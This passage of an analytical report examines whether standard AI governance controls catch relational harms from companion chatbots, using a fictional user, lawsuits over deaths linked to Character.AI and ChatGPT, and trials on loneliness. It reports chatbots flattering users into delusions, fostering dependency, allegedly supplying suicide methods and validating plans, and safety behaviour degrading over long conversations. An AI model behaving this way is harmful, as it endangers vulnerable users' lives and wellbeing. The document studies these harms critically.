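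Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, go further and question the consent itself. Data protection law assumes that people weigh up each disclosure, but an attached user may agree because of the bond. The argument seems right about later requests. If the app asked on day 20 to read Owen's calendar, he might find it hard to refuse. The argument is less convincing about day 1, when he accepted the memory feature but had no bond with Iris that could affect his judgement.

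Knox and colleagues draw a distinction that fits Owen's position better, between what a person wants now and what he wants to want. A smoker who hopes to quit, for example, may still ask for a cigarette. Owen wants to talk to Iris tonight and also wants to cut down, but a record of consent covers only his wish to talk.

Handling data well also seems to be a separate skill from showing restraint in a relationship with a user. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) reports that models handled sensitive data relatively well but were worse at supporting users without becoming a substitute attachment or making decisions for them.

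### Security controls

Security staff list what an attacker might want, work out how he could get it, then test and strengthen the defences. On a companion app, this could prevent the theft of chat logs or stop an outsider from altering a persona. Staff can also treat the user as the attacker, for example when someone tries to trick the chatbot into describing a method of suicide.

Many companies add a guard model, a second model that screens messages for dangerous content. *CompanionSafe* (2026) observes that developers built the best-known ones, including Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for broad safety risks. Whether a companion's reply is safe depends more on who the user is, what role the companion plays and what has happened over many turns.

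Owen's month involved no adversary and no dangerous content. He used the app as its makers intended, and Iris was kind to him. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested one platform and found that harm came mostly from caring and curious replies that mirrored the user, and seldom from hostile ones. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that repeated emotional reinforcement can gradually worsen children's distress without producing anything for a toxicity filter to detect.

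*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists users' emotional stability among the assets at risk. A security team that did the same would at least have to consider Owen's wellbeing. But the threat would then come from the product working as designed, and blocking an account or patching a flaw would not remove it. The team would have to decide which affectionate replies to treat as threats, and nothing in security practice would help it decide.

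### Incident response

Incident response deals with events such as outages and data breaches. Someone reports a problem, and staff then judge how serious it is, contain it, tell the people affected and look for the cause. For a companion chatbot, the process works best when the event is obvious, as it would be if Owen wrote that he wanted to die or if many users complained after an update. It can also catch harm that builds up over time, provided users complain. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions an eating-disorder support chatbot that its operator suspended after users reported that it repeatedly gave weight-loss advice.

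Owen's incident is hard to date. The best candidate is day 19, when he gave up his week off after one evening, but in the company's records that looks like a returning customer. It is also unclear who would report the incident, since Owen is content and his sister has never heard of Iris. The definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 does not rule out slow harm, because a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text counts "changes in circumstances" as events, but someone would still have to notice the change.

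A user's contentment is not good evidence that a companion chatbot is harmless, either. Deng and colleagues had 102 adults use role-play companions for seven days and then stop for seven. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt short-term relief while using the companions. After they stopped, their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse depressive symptoms. Because everyone in the study used the companions, it cannot show whether use, withdrawal or something else caused the decline. But a company that surveyed these users only during the first week would have seen the relief and missed the decline.

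### Results by control and harm

The table shows what each family of controls could plausibly catch for the five relational harms, assuming the company runs them well. The last row gives the result for Owen.

| Harm | Bias testing | Privacy controls | Security controls | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Higher rates in some groups, if the company measures dependency at all | Use of confidences beyond the stated purpose | Nothing, unless an outsider is involved | Cases that a user or relative reports |
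| Manipulation | Heavier pressure on some groups | Targeting based on data the user did not agree to share | An outsider who takes over the persona | Complaints about a particular message |
| Delusion reinforcement | Unequal rates of agreement | Little | False material planted by an outsider | A relative's report, or a threat to someone |
| Mishandled crisis | Worse detection in some languages or age groups | Disclosure of the crisis to others | Attempts to extract methods of self-harm | Most cases in which the danger is explicit |
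| Distress at change or withdrawal | Little | Loss or misuse of the user's records | An outage caused by an attack | A surge of complaints |
| Owen's thirty days | Pass | Pass, if the notice is broad | Pass | No incident |

The controls work best against a mishandled crisis and worst against dependency. Several entries also hold only if someone makes a decision that the control does not prompt, such as measuring dependency before comparing groups.

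### Where the harm comes from

Knox and colleagues' analysis of harmful traits helps explain this pattern. Their graph has eight common causes on the left, chatbot traits in the middle and eleven kinds of harm on the right. They discuss four traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, vulnerability to the product's withdrawal, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make users feel protective. They cover another fourteen in less detail.

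Owen's month fits one of their pathways. A subscription company has a reason to keep every user indefinitely, and designers who give people what they want in the moment will not build in an ending. Without a natural end, the relationship can reduce a user's autonomy and weaken his ties with other people. Iris also has what they call unconditional amiability, a constant warmth that removes the friction that might lead someone to reconsider.

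The framework's eight causes of relational harm include commercial incentives, poorly chosen training objectives and product cycles too short to show how relationships develop. None of the eight is a data leak, an intruder or unequal treatment. If the framework is right, a company would have to change some of these causes to prevent the harm, but bias, privacy, security and incident controls mostly don't address them.

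This suggests that the controls fail but does not prove it. Knox and colleagues chose to discuss privacy and bias only where they interact with companionship, so their near-absence from the graph partly reflects its scope. A trait qualified if the researchers found it plausibly harmful, and their sources included science fiction. The arrows also run only from left to right, so the graph leaves out feedback from harms to their causes. For example, Owen may become lonelier as he sees fewer people, and then turn to Iris more. The graph would make a good checklist for an impact assessment, but a company would need other evidence to decide which pathways matter most.

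### How acceptable messages add up

Teo and colleagues argue that law deals well with "one-shot" harms, which cross a defined threshold and have a traceable cause, but badly with harms that develop gradually. The same may be true of any control that scores outputs one at a time.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to show that a harmful pattern can consist entirely of true statements. A user doesn't know which of two claims is true and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each of 100 rounds, she says which claim she leans towards, and the chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true claim and otherwise supports the false one. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, on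 the assumption that the chatbot chose which piece to report at random.

Suppose she leans towards the false claim. A chatbot that did pick at random would give her evidence for it 40% of the time. One that never lied, but chose evidence to suit her whenever it could, would do so if at least one of the two pieces pointed that way:

1 − (3/5)² = 16/25 = 64%

Each such report multiplies her odds on the false claim by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the claim than against it, her odds have risen from even to about 130 to 1. That is above the 99% confidence at which the researchers call a spiral catastrophic, even though a fact-checker would have passed every message.

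In the simulations, truthful flattery in one reply in ten made such spirals significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the user about sycophancy reduced the problem but did not remove it. The model covers belief in a single fact and leaves out affection and loneliness, so it applies to Owen only by analogy.

Real conversations provide some support. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes further endorsements more likely, but the effect fades. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages halved after about two and a half replies. At that rate, an unbroken run of endorsements would eventually have about four times the influence of a single one. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent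 with its earlier messages was the strongest factor keeping the delusions going.

The order of messages cannot prove causation, and the participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. In the logs, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, so a competent check on single outputs could have caught many of these endorsements. The argument that harm accumulates across messages is therefore weaker for delusion reinforcement than for dependency, which may involve no bad message at all.

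Teo and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's ban on manipulative AI takes account of harm that accumulates over time, but they find little guidance on how to assess it.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

Many protections depend on knowing in advance who is vulnerable. Teo and colleagues point out that the law identifies vulnerable people by group, capacity or context. They argue that companion chatbots can produce "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through the interaction itself. A user may start to look after the chatbot's supposed needs to their own detriment, or become willing to pay whatever the company charges to keep the relationship.

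On day 1, Owen is an employed adult with no diagnosis, and few companies would give him special protection. By day 30, a price rise or a change in Iris's manner could hurt him in a way it could not have on day 1. A pre-launch assessment of vulnerable users would not include him.

It is less certain how much of this is new. Owen was newly divorced and knew nobody in town, and a short questionnaire could have picked that up. Deng and colleagues sorted their participants by depression, loneliness and social anxiety before the study began, and the more vulnerable groups showed less stable patterns of risk. Some of the danger is therefore visible at sign-up. But in the model by Chandra and colleagues, a user who reasons perfectly and has no weakness to screen for can still become sure of something false. This suggests screening users at sign-up and checking them again during use. Teo and colleagues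 call for longer studies of how these vulnerabilities develop.

### Monitoring whole conversations

A defender of existing controls can accept all of this and reply that the controls only need to cover longer stretches of interaction. The company already keeps logs and has staff who handle alerts, so it could scan whole conversations for signs of dependency and send the worrying ones to a reviewer.

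In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. They defined 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance and had human annotators label them. Openly available language models could detect 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one configuration, although this result may not hold for behaviours that only a few users showed.

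The study also shows why longer transcripts alone are not enough. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations (72) but in only 9.8% of users' messages, so a reviewer sampling single messages would usually miss them. Relational harm was visible in 10.5% of conversations (12). Even if all 12 were among the 72, five out of six alerts would concern someone with no visible harm. Some of those people may have been suffering in ways the transcript did not show, but intervening in every flagged conversation would annoy many contented users. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signs.

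Detecting such patterns requires long chat histories, and the histories in this study were often short. The median history spanned a tenth of a day among participants whose data had usable timestamps. The researchers also manually removed 41 transcripts that were purely role play. A company would have to automate that step on an app where people write stories as well as confide.

Messages are also hard to interpret. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) notes that the same words can reflect healthy processing in one conversation and a worrying pattern in another. "I'd rather talk to you than anyone" might be a joke, a reaction to a bad week or a sign of dependency. *CompanionSim* (2026) distinguishes "red light" refusals, for requests such as bomb-making instructions, from "yellow light" warnings, for isolation or dependency that builds over many sessions. It adds that long-term monitoring is difficult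 because the possible paths of a conversation multiply with every message.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise people, increase surveillance and lead companies to restrict accounts wrongly. They judge their own classifier unfit for automated enforcement. Their statistical method needs only yes-or-no labels, so they suggest a company could study trends while exposing less raw text, but a person or a model would still have to read the conversations to produce the labels.

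As the defender says, many of the necessary procedures already exist. Incident teams know how to log, rank and escalate problems, and they could do the same for slow harms. But they would still need a definition of the harmful pattern, a threshold for acting on it, and a way to decide what to do about a user who has not complained. Bias, privacy, security and incident controls don't provide any of these. If Owen never mentioned his late mornings or his attempts to cut down, his log would look much like that of someone enjoying a new hobby.

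## What the records of individual cases show

Owen is fictional, and nobody in his story complained. The cases that reach court are at the other extreme, because someone has died and a family has hired lawyers. Three of them have detailed public records, one involving a companion chatbot on Character.AI and two involving ChatGPT.

News reports often don't distinguish between the kinds of statement in these records. A complaint gives one side's allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. A company may admit a weakness in its product without admitting that the product harmed anyone, and police can identify who died without establishing the reason. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths in these three cases.

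### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III turned 14 in April 2023, began using Character.AI shortly afterwards, and died by suicide before he turned 15. His mother alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Browning (2026) recounts in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that he had talked to a persona modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

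His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. She alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, with a chatbot that presented itself as a real person and even a lover. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

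Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the Free Speech Center, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbots and that a contrary ruling could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The company did not admit fault in that request or in a public statement, in which it said it cared deeply about its users' safety.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The surviving claims were wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She also dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech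 "at this stage", but she let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech.

Conway also held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. This puts the possible fault in how the company built the app, where Knox and colleagues also place many of the causes of relational harm. A company that only screened individual replies would not be examining the defects the judge said it could be liable for.

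The ruling may be a poor guide to later cases. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant cannot automatically appeal such a decision immediately. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence, and no trial revealed what Character.AI's systems had recorded about Setzer.

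### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety. Fraser and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which users start with a practical task and drift into a relationship. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, validated his plans and drew him away from his family.

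The complaint gives unusually detailed counts. The family attributes the flags, scores and hours to OpenAI's own systems, but the figures are the family's and no court has tested them.

| Measure | Family's figure |
|---|---|
| Raine's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
| Flagged messages scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
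| Flagged messages scored above 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 to 3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 |
| Average use per day | 3.7 hours by March 2025 |
| Conversations with mental health themes | 67% |

Only 23 of the 377 flagged messages (6%) scored above 90%. A company that passed only those to a reviewer would still have sent 23 messages from one teenager's account. If the figures are right, the software detected the danger many times and nobody acted on the result. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could end conversations or send messages for human review, and already refused requests for copyrighted text automatically, but never stopped any of Raine's conversations.

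Scoring items one at a time also missed signs of risk. According to the family, an image Raine uploaded in his last conversation scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier warnings. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the detector's accuracy at up to 99.8%, but accuracy is a weak measure for rare events. If two messages in every thousand concern self-harm, a filter that never flags anything would be 99.8% accurate.

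His parents also blame changes to the rules OpenAI set for its models. They say ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it was released in 2022. In May 2024 the company told the model to give users who raised the subject a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. This timing doesn't show that the February change caused the increase, because his distress was also deepening during those months.

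The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. OpenAI may instead have made the first change because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Either way, the changes affected people in crisis. If a company following ISO/IEC 42001 judged such changes significant, it would have to repeat its impact assessment before making them.

### What OpenAI has admitted, and its defence

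On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about people in distress. In a passage quoted in the *First Amended Complaint*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that first points a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

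The complaint also draws on test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o, the older model that Raine used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two tests may have used different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a company that relied on the first score would have misjudged how the model behaved in use.

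According to Briefly's news summary *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of a message, and that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. All these statements are about the product in general, and OpenAI did not concede in any of them that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

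The company denied this in a court filing on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death.

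According to Fortune's (2025) summary, the family says the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often didn't. The number of referrals is compatible with that account. It also raises a problem for designers of crisis protocols, which are set procedures for detecting signs of suicide or acute distress and directing the user to help. A company that counted each referral as a success would have recorded more than 100 successes with Raine, but by the tenth or twentieth, the repetition was a sign that referral wasn't working and that someone should try something else.

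OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid use of the service for self-harm. That argument may matter in court, but it is weak evidence of a working control. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider foreseeable misuse, and a teenager using a homework tool without permission is easy to foresee. According to the family, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Raine was 16.

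### The deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Carrier Management (2025) attributes this account to the police and the state medical examiner. Almost everything in the public record about ChatGPT's role in the deaths is an allegation.

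Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). He had talked to the chatbot for months about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him. According to the suit, he came to believe that he had made ChatGPT conscious and that he carried an implanted device connected with a divine mission.

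Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate claims that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The estate says in its complaint that the deaths would not have happened without this "relationship", but it also mentions his 2018 divorce and his struggles with alcohol, so other explanations are possible.

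OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because the first covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and he did not decide either one.

The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and that the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The admission is not about Soelberg, but it comes close to describing sycophancy in a long relationship, which makes the estates' account more plausible. A court would still need to see what the chatbot told Soelberg and how he responded.

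### Where the lawsuits stand

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, brought together 12 suits over ChatGPT, including the Raine case and the Adams estate's case, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. The order also put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the San Francisco lawsuits over ChatGPT. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*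 described the families as still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible. Seeborg's ruling allows the Soelberg estate's separate federal suit to continue alongside the others.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four of the newer suits in October, in the same week that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that a chatbot he had trusted for schoolwork led his son into increasingly dark philosophical discussions. Habib died a year after Raine, so the allegations extend beyond ChatGPT as it was in early 2025.

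OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would shield it from strict product liability, the rule that a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families argue that choosing emotional intimacy over safety is a design defect. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product could affect how much a management system helps a company in court. Records of careful risk assessment are useful against a negligence claim, but they would probably count for less under strict liability.

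### Shorter records

Other cases have thinner public records but widen the range of people and products involved. A Belgian father died by suicide after weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a companion chatbot on the app Chai. Fraser and colleagues list his case among those in which a chatbot reinforced suicidal thoughts. They also list Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after exchanges with a Replika chatbot that appeared to encourage him. A British court sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

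Browning describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address. He fell on the way to his train and died three days later. He had expressed no wish to hurt himself or anyone else, so a filter for suicidal or violent messages would not have flagged his conversations.

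### From signals to controls

The table traces each of the three main cases to the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and similar frameworks. It relies on the plaintiffs' accounts and on hindsight, and it does not show whether either company followed the standard.

| Case | Signal in the company's data | Control that could have acted | Relational harm with no control assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Romantic conversations with a 14-year-old | Impact assessment that considered children, backed by age checks | Dependency on a persona presented as a lover |
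| Raine, the crisis | 377 flagged messages, at a rising weekly rate | Incident response with human review | None, since the existing control covers a mishandled crisis |
| Raine, the relationship | 3.7 hours a day, sessions past 2 a.m. and a stored remark that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline" | Monitoring, if the company had set a criterion for heavy use | Dependency |
| Soelberg | Months of messages about surveillance and plots to kill him | Monitoring of how often the model agreed with such beliefs | Delusion reinforcement |

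The general standards cover Raine's crisis fairly well, because incident response is best at handling explicit danger. If the family's account is right, detection did not lead to action. A strict auditor could have found that failure by asking what happened after a flag.

A company tracking usage could count a user who spends 3.7 hours a day on its service and calls it his lifeline as a success. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to treat heavy use as a warning, or make anyone responsible for investigating it. Human review of the flagged messages might have revealed how much time he spent on the service, but only because he was also writing about suicide. If he had been just as isolated and attached but had not mentioned self-harm, none of the 377 flags would have existed.

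Soelberg's case shows a different weakness. Many companies screen for violent intent, but a man who believes others are trying to kill him describes himself as the victim, so his messages might contain no threat until very late, if at all. The warning signs would have been how often the chatbot agreed with him and whether it added new suspects. Mehta and colleagues' work on chat logs suggests that software can measure this, but a company would first have to decide to measure agreement with delusions.

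His mother was also at risk from his conversations with ChatGPT, though she took no part in them. The reporting channel in ISO/IEC 42001 might have helped a worried relative or friend, but only if they knew what he was discussing.

A company would need data on all its users, not only these histories, to set a good threshold for human review. A rule that sent any under-18 account with more than five flagged messages in a week to a reviewer would have caught Raine at some point between December and April. But one case can't show how many other teenagers the rule would catch, how many of them would be in danger, or whether a reviewer's message would help.

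### What can be inferred from a lawsuit

Fraser and colleagues call cases like these "sentinel events", which reveal plausible ways that serious harm can happen. They find the same features across platforms: intense emotional exchanges, a chatbot that seems human, the reinforcement of harmful or delusional beliefs, and no effective interruption or referral to a person. This pattern is informative because the users had little else in common. A conventional risk assessment would cover a 14-year-old in a romantic role play, a 16-year-old doing homework and a 56-year-old who feared assassins in different places.

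The same researchers state that the cases do not establish general causality. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, for example, make it harder to say that ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't rule out that it contributed, since people already at risk may be the most affected by a bad reply. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsibly designed chatbot raises the narrower question of whether he would have lived if someone had acted on the flags. A chat log can show when someone could have intervened, but not whether intervening would have saved him.

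Lawsuits are also a skewed sample. Lawyers prefer cases with a grave injury and a vivid record, and a complaint quotes the exchanges that help the plaintiff. OpenAI's appeal to a "full reading" of Raine's chats is self-interested but reasonable. Fatal cases more often involve crises and delusions than slow dependency, which seldom gives anyone grounds to sue. A standard built only on these records might therefore produce good crisis protocols and still miss cases like Owen's.

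The number of coordinated suits grew from 12 to 33 in ten months, but that number also depends on publicity and on how many families find a lawyer, so its growth does not measure how common the harm is. Deaths involving chatbots may be more numerous than the known cases suggest. Fraser and colleagues point out that coroners and clinicians rarely record whether someone had been using a chatbot. But court records also leave out people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis, so these cases cannot show how the harm compares with the benefit.

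## What experiments with people and tests of models show

A lawsuit concerns one person, and nobody can know how that person would have fared with a different chatbot. Randomised trials divide many people into groups by chance and give each group a different chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in the chatbot they use, so a later difference in loneliness or attachment probably comes from the chatbot. Researchers also test chatbots directly, with a script or another AI model playing the user.

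Many trials give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores normally vary. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one. Most effects on wellbeing in these trials are small, but the effect on a few people can be large even when the average is small.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

The evidence that AI companions help users is strongest for effects over minutes and days. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can ease loneliness because users feel heard. The Greek newspaper *To Vima* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes with an AI companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 20 percentage points with the AI companion and 19 with a person, and did not fall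 in the other groups.

The relief can last longer than an afternoon. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments that found temporary relief over a week. It also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students without the app.

A companion chatbot that eases loneliness more than YouTube can still be a poor substitute for human company. In a trial in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured people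 somewhat, because the paired students had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. The team registered its questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

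After allowing for time spent, people who used a chatbot with an engaging voice scored slightly lower than text users on emotional dependence (a coefficient of −0.11 on a 1-to-5 scale) and on loneliness (−0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). A checklist that treated every human-like feature as a risk would have ranked these designs wrongly, at least for moderate use.

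The trial also found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than Owen's three hours a night. The trial therefore cannot rule out serious dependency among much heavier users.

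### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that pushes those activations towards a chosen trait, and added it to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model:

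new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ set the direction and strength of the change to the model. At +1 the chatbot was warm, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the unaltered model. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because participants could not easily talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner.

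Researchers gave 2,028 UK adults one of five versions of a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topic, either emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The appeal of the warm versions faded with use. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

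The effects on engagement and attachment were strongest at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, because very effusive versions put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was at λ = 0.28. A company that chose its chatbot's manner by asking people to rate short conversations would overestimate how much those people would like the chatbot a month later, and could easily settle near the dose that produced the most attachment.

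The researchers looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and found this pattern in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the chatbot was relationship-seeking and the conversations were emotional, there was one more for every 11 people. The pattern is a warning sign but falls short of dependency.

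On average, a month with a warmer chatbot neither helped nor hurt emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which excludes even a small average effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics, possibly because talking about politics did some good. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, though the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

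### Trials with a group that went without

Two trials from 2026 compared people who used chatbots with people who used them less or carried on as normal. The larger, from the economic research network CESifo, involved 12,365 French adults. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that half of them had personal conversations with a chatbot over 28 days while the other half carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

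This is the most direct evidence so far that chatbot conversations can displace human company. But Osmonbekov does not say how large the changes were, and a trial of 12,000 people can detect very small ones. The researchers also asked people to have these conversations, so the results may differ for people who seek out a companion because they have nobody else.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person, but its mood and broader wellbeing did not improve significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

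Most of these participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A chatbot may therefore leave someone lonelier without any relationship forming, by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation with another person. A company that used loneliness as its only measure of relational harm would not distinguish this effect from harm caused by a relationship with the chatbot.

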